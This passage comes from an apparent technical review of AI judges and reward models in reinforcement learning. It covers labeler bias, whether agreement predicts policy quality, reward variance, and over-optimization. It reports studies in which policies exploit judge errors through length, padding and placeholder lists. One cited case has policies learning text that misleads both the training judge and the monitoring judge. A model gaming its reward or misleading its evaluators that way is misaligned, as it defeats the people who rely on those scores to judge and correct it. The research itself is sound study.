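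To test it, the researchers used a sentiment model or Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of people to supply the target labels and judge the results. They built a different bias into the AI labels for each of three tasks, and these labels matched the target labels 63 to 67 percent of the time. By default, 20 percent of the labels were target labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model for movie reviews and against answers from the datasets for the other two tasks.

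| Task | What the AI labels favored | Simple mixture | With correction | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | The first answer in close cases | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogues | Answers the labeler might have written itself | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered between 29 and 55 percent of the performance lost to the biased labels. When a GPT model judged the policies instead, the gains were 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogues. The dialogue gain is small enough to be due to chance, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. Still, the correction helps when target labels are scarce. On summaries, the corrected method scored 73.4 percent with 10 percent target labels, slightly more than the simple mixture scored with 30 percent target labels.

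Other methods try to infer the bias without a trusted set of labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart their scores are. If the estimate is above 50 percent, training treats the label as reversed. Because these features are the same whichever answer the label prefers, the method can learn that labels are unreliable when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that the error usually favors the longer one.

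Human labels can correct a bias in AI labels only if the annotators don't share it, and annotators increasingly have access to AI tools. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models labelers who may rely on an AI assistant instead of their own effort. If they do, their labels contain the assistant's mistakes, and comparing AI labels with theirs makes the AI labels look more accurate than they are. The paper proposes mixing in tasks on which the assistant is set to suggest a wrong label, and paying a bonus to labelers who give the right one.

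## Does a judge that agrees more train a better model?

A judge whose verdicts are barely better than guessing usually trains a poor policy. Above that level, the judge that agrees most often with a reference judge does not reliably train the best policy. Agreement statistics count how many individual verdicts match, while training depends on how the judge ranks a policy's answers to the same prompt and how far apart it scores them. The experiments on this question measure agreement, and usually the trained policy too, against stronger models or reward models rather than people.

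### Twelve judges for medical, legal and financial answers

The largest direct test is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, in which Plesner and colleagues trained policies with real judges instead of artificial errors. They first had 52 models judge whether answers to difficult HealthBench prompts met rubric criteria, and compared the verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9 to 95.5 percent. The highest agreement came from Opus 4.6 itself, run with less reasoning and three criteria per call instead of one.

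The researchers then used 12 of the models as judges to train Qwen3 policies of three sizes, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Three reference judges (Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained policies on other tasks. The researchers also measured how well each training judge agreed with the reference judges' labels. The table shows results for a mixture of hard and easier HealthBench tasks, averaged over the three reference judges. It omits the twelfth training judge, Qwen3 8B, whose policies collapsed. A dash means no completed run is available.

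| Training judge | F1 with references | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
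| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did the most damage. Its precision and true positive rate imply a Youden's J below 0.1, barely above the theoretical break-even point. Under this judge, the 8B policy hardly changed, but the 1.7B policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens (words or word fragments) to about one.

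Further up the table, a higher F1 does not always come with a better policy. GPT oss 20B has the second-highest F1 but trained an 8B policy that scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20, with an F1 ten points lower, trained one that scored 0.46. GPT oss 20B also has the higher Youden's J, at about 0.7 against 0.5. On the hard tasks alone, GPT oss 20B again has the higher F1 (0.78 against 0.71) and the worse policy (0.28 against 0.32). The paper lists the same agreement figures for Grok on the hard tasks as on the mixture, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

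Training with GPT oss 20B as the judge also left both smaller policies below their starting scores. The judge may not be the only cause, because the published averages imply that these two policies got worse on the easier tasks with every judge. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, for example, the 1.7B policy's score rose from 0.08 to 0.26 on hard tasks but fell from about 0.42 to 0.37 on easier ones.

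The results for law and finance come from PRBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by professionals. In finance, six of the eight judges trained policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, although these judges' accuracy ranged from 81 to 91 percent. GPT OSS 120B was the second most accurate judge, at 90 percent, but its policy scored only 0.38. In law, GPT OSS 120B trained the lowest-scoring policy.

Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. *SeekJudge* (2026), which used GRPO to train agents to operate computers, provides a rough estimate of this variation. Its repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the HealthBench runs varied as much, two equally good judges would produce policies more than 5.5 points apart about one time in 20. The seven best 8B policies in the table are within 5 points of each other, although their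 judges' F1 ranges from 0.70 to 0.83, so the experiment doesn't show which of those seven judges is best. The 9-point gap between Grok and GPT oss 20B is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also one of the most extreme of 55 possible comparisons.

### How much agreement does predict

The same data give good reason to think that judges that agree more train better models. Among the 11 judges in the table, the rank correlation between F1 and the 8B policy's score is 0.71 on the hard tasks, but only 0.36 on the mixed ones.

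Plesner and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in policy scores each judge statistic explained, after accounting for the policy's size, the subject, the difficulty of the tasks and the reference judge. The choice of training judge explained another 25.5 percent of the variation. The training judge's accuracy alone explained 16.5 percent, about two thirds of that amount, and its F1 explained a little under half of the 25.5 percent. Its repeatability explained almost nothing.

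These figures exclude Qwen3 8B as a judge. When it is included and only the 8B policies are counted, no agreement statistic explained more than about a tenth as much as the judge's identity did. Including one judge that failed despite respectable agreement is enough to make agreement look nearly useless.

Choosing the judge with the highest agreement would have worked well in this experiment. Averaged over the three references, Gemma 4 31B had the highest F1 on hard and mixed tasks in all three subjects. Using it every time captured 91 percent of the available improvement, the second-best result among 20 selection rules. The improvement captured is:

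share captured = (score with the chosen judge − starting score) ÷ (best score with any judge − starting score)

The best rule, at 95 percent, was to always use Gemma 4 26B, but the researchers picked that judge because they had seen how well its policies performed.

### A cut-off of 80 percent

Developers often set a minimum level of agreement and choose the cheapest judge that meets it. Plesner and colleagues tested this rule with a minimum accuracy of 80 percent against the reference, choosing the cheapest judge overall if none qualified. They applied it to 18 combinations of subject, difficulty and reference judge, all with the 8B policy.

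| Rule | Average share captured | HealthBench, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy | 82% | 46% |
| Cheapest judge, no minimum | 82% | 46% |
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 99% |

The minimum made almost no difference because the cheapest judge, GPT OSS 20B, usually met it. This judge had high agreement but produced disappointing policies. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, it captured less than half of the available improvement, and the rounded scores in the earlier table imply about a third.

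This is a poor test of cut-offs in general, because a cut-off is useful when the cheapest judge is bad, and here the worst judge was not the cheapest. But raising the cut-off didn't help either. The cheapest judge with an F1 of at least 0.65 captured 80 percent, and the cheapest with at least 0.70 captured 79 percent.

An accuracy of 80 percent is also closer to the practical maximum than it sounds. The reference judges, which are leading models, agreed with each other on 84 to 91 percent of 454 HealthBench criteria. Gemma 4 31B agreed with them on 86 percent, which is within that range. A cut-off of 90 percent would have excluded some of the reference judges.

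A cheap judge saves a lot of money. At the recorded prices, grading 1,000 HealthBench answers costs $133.20 with Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. A run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 96,000 gradings, which would cost about $12,800 with Opus, $43 with Gemma and $8 with GPT oss. Most of the difference between Opus and Gemma comes from the price per token, since Opus uses only 1.44 times as many tokens with the same settings.

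Replacing Opus with Gemma as the judge saves thousands of dollars, but replacing Gemma with GPT oss 20B saves only $35 and lowered HealthBench scores by several points. Training a policy with a reference judge was too expensive to try, so the results don't show that Gemma trains policies as well as Opus would.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A judge with lower agreement can give a better training signal. The earlier chest-pain rubric, for example, gives 5 points for urging emergency care and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 2 for recommending a dose. Suppose the policy writes four answers, where only the first two urge emergency care and none asks about duration or recommends a dose.

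| Judge | Correct verdicts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12 of 12 | 0.625, 0.625, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Wrongly passes all four on duration | 8 of 12 | 1, 1, 0.375, 0.375 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Confuses the first and third answers on emergency care | 10 of 12 | 0, 0.625, 0.625, 0 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

The judge with 83 percent agreement gives no useful signal, but the judge with 67 percent agreement gives exactly the right advantages, because its mistake raises every reward by the same amount and GRPO subtracts the mean.

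The weight of each criterion matters too. If the judge in the last row had confused two answers on a criterion worth 1 point instead of 5, it would have had the same agreement but done much less harm. F1 and accuracy count both mistakes equally. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that unweighted F1 doesn't measure whether the weighted rewards give competing answers the right relative advantages.

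### Ratings instead of pass-or-fail verdicts

Agreement also doesn't capture ties, where a judge gives different answers the same score. If two answers both urge emergency care, one clearly and the other vaguely, a judge limited to true or false may pass both. A judge that rates the criterion from 0 to 10 can give the first answer 10 and the second 6, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from.

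Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats by training two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific rubrics, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the finished policies. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. The largest advantage for ratings with that judge was 0.589 versus 0.557, on questions about academic research. Most of the other advantages were about 0.01 or less.

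If the formats were equally good, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23 percent of the time. The evidence favoring ratings is stronger for gpt-oss-20b, even though its ratings agreed less with three stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did. Those accuracy scores aren't quite comparable, since a rating one point away from the reference still counts as 90 percent correct, while a wrong verdict counts as zero.

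Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings worked better because they produced fewer ties and fewer groups in which every answer got the same reward. Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They told the judge to give only a verdict instead of explaining its reasoning first. With gpt-oss-20b judging medical answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the share of tied pairs rose from 35 to 69 percent, and the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 6 to 39 percent. The finished policy scored about the same on both medical tests (0.262 and 0.323, compared with 0.261 and 0.321). A policy can evidently lose a third of its groups and still learn enough from the rest, at least over a full training run.

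Marking all the criteria in one call takes less compute but tends to create more ties. On scientific answers from the same policy, Qwen2.5-3B tied 26 percent of pairs when it marked the criteria separately and 64 percent when it marked them together. The policy's score on the science test fell from 0.516 to 0.494. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, was much less affected.

Other work points in the same direction:

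- Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict GPT-4o's verdicts on rubric criteria. A probe on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no, raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out yes-or-no verdicts raised it only to 0.594.
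- *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge in its training setup and found that a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with one of 235 billion parameters and with a leading commercial model. The 235-billion-parameter judge produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed.
- In *SeekJudge*, a model-based judge with finer-grained rewards trained agents that succeeded 3.3 points more often on test tasks than agents trained with the rule-based reward. The standard error was 1.15 points.

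The result of Xie and colleagues is also evidence that closer agreement helps training, because the small probe matched GPT-4o's verdicts much better than the larger model's written verdicts did, with a macro F1 of 0.835 against 0.609. But the probe also gave finer scores, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. GPT-4o's labels were reasonable, matching 90.9 percent of human verdicts, weighted by importance, in an audit of 600 decisions on a related dataset.

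### Accurate scores that barely differ

Even without exact ties, scores can be too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training extremely slow. The property that matters is reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)², over the policy's answers to one prompt

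Suppose two reward models rank four equally likely answers in the correct order. One scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other scores them 0.54, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.46. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100 percent, but the second model's reward variance is one hundredth of the first's.

Training tries to raise the policy's average score. If all its likely answers score about the same, making one of them more common hardly changes that average. Mathematicians call such an objective flat: the slope that tells the algorithm which way to move is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the slope also can't steepen quickly during training. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount therefore grows at least in proportion to:

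1 ÷ (reward variance)^(1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 100 makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long. This minimum applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's own score.

An inaccurate reward model can train a policy much faster than an accurate one. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer a high score and put all the others in the wrong order. It would get almost every pair wrong, but it would move the policy straight towards the excellent answer. Razin and colleagues use this extreme case in their proof, and they don't suggest that accuracy is bad. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

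The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the variance is calculated over the answers that policy is likely to write. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but rarely the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all the policy's answers the same low score.

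### The test of the variance theory

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the reference and trained five others on its preferences. The five differed in their mix of training pairs from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, and from other models. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by squeezing the reference's scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

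| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The reference itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

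The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, it improved more with one of the imperfect reward models than with the reference, although the reference defined improvement. The imperfect models' advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner with them and sometimes fell.

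After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation arises partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They also tested only a handful of reward models.

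A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise to match. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues also found that the right reward model depends on the policy, and in their tests it mattered whether the two came from the same model lineage.

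The theory needs care when applied to GRPO because Razin and colleagues mostly trained with RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so the two sets of scores in the example give the same advantages. This removes the problem if the small differences are real. But if the judge's scores also vary at random by 0.05, that noise would hardly affect the widely spaced scores but would often reverse the order of the close ones, and GRPO would magnify the mistakes. Multiplying the scores also magnifies the noise, and it did not change the pattern of results when Razin and colleagues tried it. Under GRPO, the spread of a judge's scores therefore matters mainly relative to their noise.

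### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by asking which mistakes matter. Some are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. Others can speed up training, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers.

In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's internal score at this rate:

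rate = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise. With correct rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. Each answer gains at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains 12 times as fast because it is more common, and it can crowd out the excellent one for a long time.

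If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01. The excellent answer's rate rises to 0.0099 and the mediocre answer's becomes slightly negative, so the policy moves towards the excellent answer. This would be a serious error on an agreement statistic, since the judge is wrong about nearly a third of the policy's answers. For the same reason, partial credit can slow training if partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones. This also weakens the case for 0-to-10 ratings, which give partial credit to mediocre answers.

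Shang and colleagues used the theory to develop versions of pairwise accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is. Across three model families, these usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so the new measures are not yet a dependable way to choose a judge.

### Two earlier tests

Researchers noticed the weak link between accuracy and results before a theory explained it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of preference labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the reference, with the other nine as judges, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much a policy improved when trained on the judge, as a fraction of its improvement when trained on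 the reference.

The Spearman correlation between a judge's accuracy and this result was 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. It was 0.75 for best-of-n selection, in which the judge picks the highest-scoring of several answers without any training of the policy. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but judges with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

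The difference between the two methods makes sense because selection depends only on which answer scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for selection, however close its scores are. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark strongly predicts how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection.

Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Testing the judge on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most measures. When the total number of answers was fixed, using more answers per prompt was generally better than using more prompts. This fits the idea that a training judge has to rank competing answers to one prompt. For PPO, the most informative pairs consisted of a very good answer and an average one, probably because training soon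 moves the policy beyond bad answers.

The main limit of this experiment is that the judges and references shared a starting model and most of their training data. Their errors came from random label flips, which are milder than the consistent biases of real judges. The 90 pairs also involve only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained T5 models, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. They varied each reward model's accuracy by stopping its training at different points. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate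 accuracy.

The evidence that a less accurate judge trains a better model is weak. The reward models that scored the finished policies were only 70 to 78 percent accurate, about the same as the best training judges, so the policy they scored highest may not be the best. Stopping a reward model's training early also changes how widely its scores vary, so accuracy was not the only difference between the judges. On relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one, as the later theory would predict, but on factual accuracy its scores varied less. The results suggest that accuracy wasn't the deciding factor over the narrow range tested, but they don't show that a developer should prefer a less accurate judge.

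### Biases shared with the reference

All these comparisons depend on the reference scoring better policies higher. Plesner and colleagues used the same three models to measure the judges' agreement and to score the finished policies. Any error that a training judge shares with those models therefore inflates both the judge's agreement and the score of any policy that exploits the error. This would make agreement look like a better predictor of policy quality than it is.

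A bias shared by all the judges could instead make differences between them hard to see. If the judges and the references all favor long answers, every policy can raise its score by writing more, however accurate its judge is on other points. The policies would then end up with similar scores.

The PRBench runs are consistent with this. With every judge, the average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. By the end, between 35 and 96 percent of answers were cut off at the limit, depending on the policy. The share was highest for the finance policy trained with GPT oss 120B, which may help explain its low score. *QUBRIC* reports a similar problem with a Claude Sonnet judge, which rewarded longer responses and so led more of the policy's outputs to reach the maximum length.

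Longer answers may simply meet more criteria, and Plesner and colleagues say their data can't separate useful detail from padding. To test whether the extra agreement of a judge like Gemma 4 31B produces a better model, people would need to compare policies trained with it to policies trained with a judge such as Mistral 4 Small, without knowing which was which.

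## Why can a judge that passed its checks stop helping later in training?

A judge's agreement figure describes the answers used to measure it, but training changes the answers the model produces. Training favors whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates. If these become common, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Most experiments on this problem use a stronger model, rather than people, to measure true quality.

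### How training finds a judge's mistakes

A standard result describes where training with a KL penalty ends up if it runs to completion. The probability of each answer becomes proportional to:

starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are good and deserve a score of 8, 69.9 percent are ordinary and deserve 5, and 0.1 percent are confident padding and deserve 3. The judge scores the good and ordinary answers correctly but gives the padding 9. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker and the policy moves further from the starting model.

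| 1 ÷ β | Share of padding | Judge's average score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 7.70 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 8.01 | 7.86 |
| 4 | 15.4% | 8.15 | 7.23 |
| 6 | 57.4% | 8.57 | 5.13 |
| 8 | 90.9% | 8.91 | 3.46 |

Before training, a random test set of 100 answers would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no padding, in which case the judge would look perfect. The judge's average score wouldn't reveal the problem later either, because it rises in every row.

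How soon a policy exploits a judge's mistake depends partly on how easily the policy comes across it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into a judge to study when policies exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in experiments of this kind exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task, so a short trial run could easily miss those biases.

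### Errors that grow during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's mistakes spread. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

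The weak judge's Youden's J on medical criteria was lower than the 0.83 in the earlier table of real judges, because that number was calculated from errors as shares of all verdicts instead of from false positive and false negative rates.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the share of this credit that all three panel members rejected.

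| Judge | Subject | New credit that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge rewarded as progress was therefore not progress according to the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

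The kinds of mistakes the judges made hardly changed during training. The most common was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A developer could therefore learn what a policy is likely to exploit by reading the criteria a judge wrongly marked as met before training, though counting these mistakes wouldn't predict how common they will become.

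### The curves of over-optimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues described this rise and fall with two simple curves, using a large reward model as the reference judge. They measured how far the new policy had moved from the starting model by KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the new policy's answers. In the curves, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and quality is the reference judge's score for the new policy minus its score for the starting model.

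| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Slope is zero when | a − 2bd = 0 | a − b ln d − b = 0 |
| Distance d at the peak | a ÷ (2b) | e^(a ÷ b − 1) |
| Quality at the peak | a² ÷ (4b) | b × e^(a ÷ b − 1) |
| Back to starting quality at | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

Here a measures how much the policy gains at first, and b measures how quickly the judge's guidance gets worse as the policy moves away. Both depend on the judge and the method. Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. Best-of-n selection peaks at a distance of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 6 answers. With a more robust judge whose b is 0.5, the peak is twice as high and comes at a distance of 2, or about 147 answers. For reinforcement learning, the same change in b moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20 and makes it 3.7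 times as high.

b fell smoothly as the reward models got larger. The researchers chose the form of the curve for best-of-n selection using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit at 60,000. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But a safe distance for best-of-n selection is a poor guide to a safe distance for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further to achieve a similar gain.

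Over-optimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If a judge's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any rise in score that reflects real improvement is:

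variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every rise in the score is real, so the policy still improves, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

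### Watching with a second judge

A developer can look for over-optimization by periodically having a stronger judge score the policy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored every training answer, as well as the answers to a separate test, HealthBench-Hard. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored only the test answers.

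Both scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's rose to 72 percent. In a second run on science rubrics, the reference judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap is not evidence of over-optimization, since one judge may simply be stricter. The evidence is that the scores moved in opposite directions. Suppose each judge had a fixed bias:

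training judge's score = quality + c₁

reference judge's score = quality + c₂

If both judges' biases stayed constant, any change in quality would change both scores by the same amount, and the gap between them would stay at c₁ − c₂. But one score rose and the other fell, so at least one judge's bias must have changed as the policy changed.

The curves don't show which judge's bias changed. Claude Sonnet could have become stricter towards a new style of answer, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Those from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run all of them reached the length limit. This supports the reference judge's scores, although part of the drop may come from answers being cut off.

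### Removing criteria at random

If the rubric stays the same throughout training, the policy can keep exploiting the same weakness in it. For example, if any answer that opens with a tidy bulleted summary counts as "well-organized", the policy can earn that credit on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. To counter this, Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, which kept the rewards comparable, and used the full rubric for testing.

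Randomly removing criteria doesn't change how much a trick earns on average relative to other ways of scoring, but it makes the trick's reward less steady. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

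The table gives the reference judge's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters.

| | No removal | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The late averages of smaller models improved by 0 to 5.3 points. On medical rubrics, removing 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none. Each setting was run only once, so differences of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

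Randomly removing criteria from a rubric works less well when some of them overlap. If two criteria test nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50 percent, and it further improved scores late in training for all three model sizes.

### When the second judge is misled too

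Two-judge monitoring relies on the reference judge detecting what the training judge misses. Liu and colleagues showed how this can fail. They fine-tuned judges on scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They then measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 examples from a public dataset, not on answers from the policies they were about to train.

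| Judge | Alpha with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Fell late in training |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 0.90 | Fell late in training |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained only on the reference judge's scores | 0.86 | Stayed low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also trained on its reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
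| Reasoning, 8 billion, also trained on its reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Agreement was almost the same for all five judges and did not predict which policies would do well. The third and fourth judges had practically equal alphas but opposite results. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the decline and led to a higher peak, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

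The policies in the last two rows earned their rising scores partly by writing text that misleads judges, as described earlier. The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. It preferred one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn it about the pattern did not help.

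Monitoring such a run with gpt-oss-120b would not reveal the problem. The training judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, which may have given them the same weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether a judge from another company would have caught the problem. One warning sign was that the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A jump like that is a good reason for people to read the answers.

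### Why accuracy among the best answers matters most

Training concentrates on the answers that the judge ranks highest, so the judge's mistakes do the most harm among those answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Chasing the Tail* for policies that follow the formula at the start of this section. They rank the starting model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then the average true rank of its answers, where an answer that the judge ranks at u has weight e^(u ÷ β).

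Consider two flawed judges. One puts the worse half of the answers in exactly the reverse order, and the other does this to the better half. Each is wrong on a quarter of all pairs, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent. The formula gives these win rates:

| β | Perfect judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 75% | 63% |
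| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

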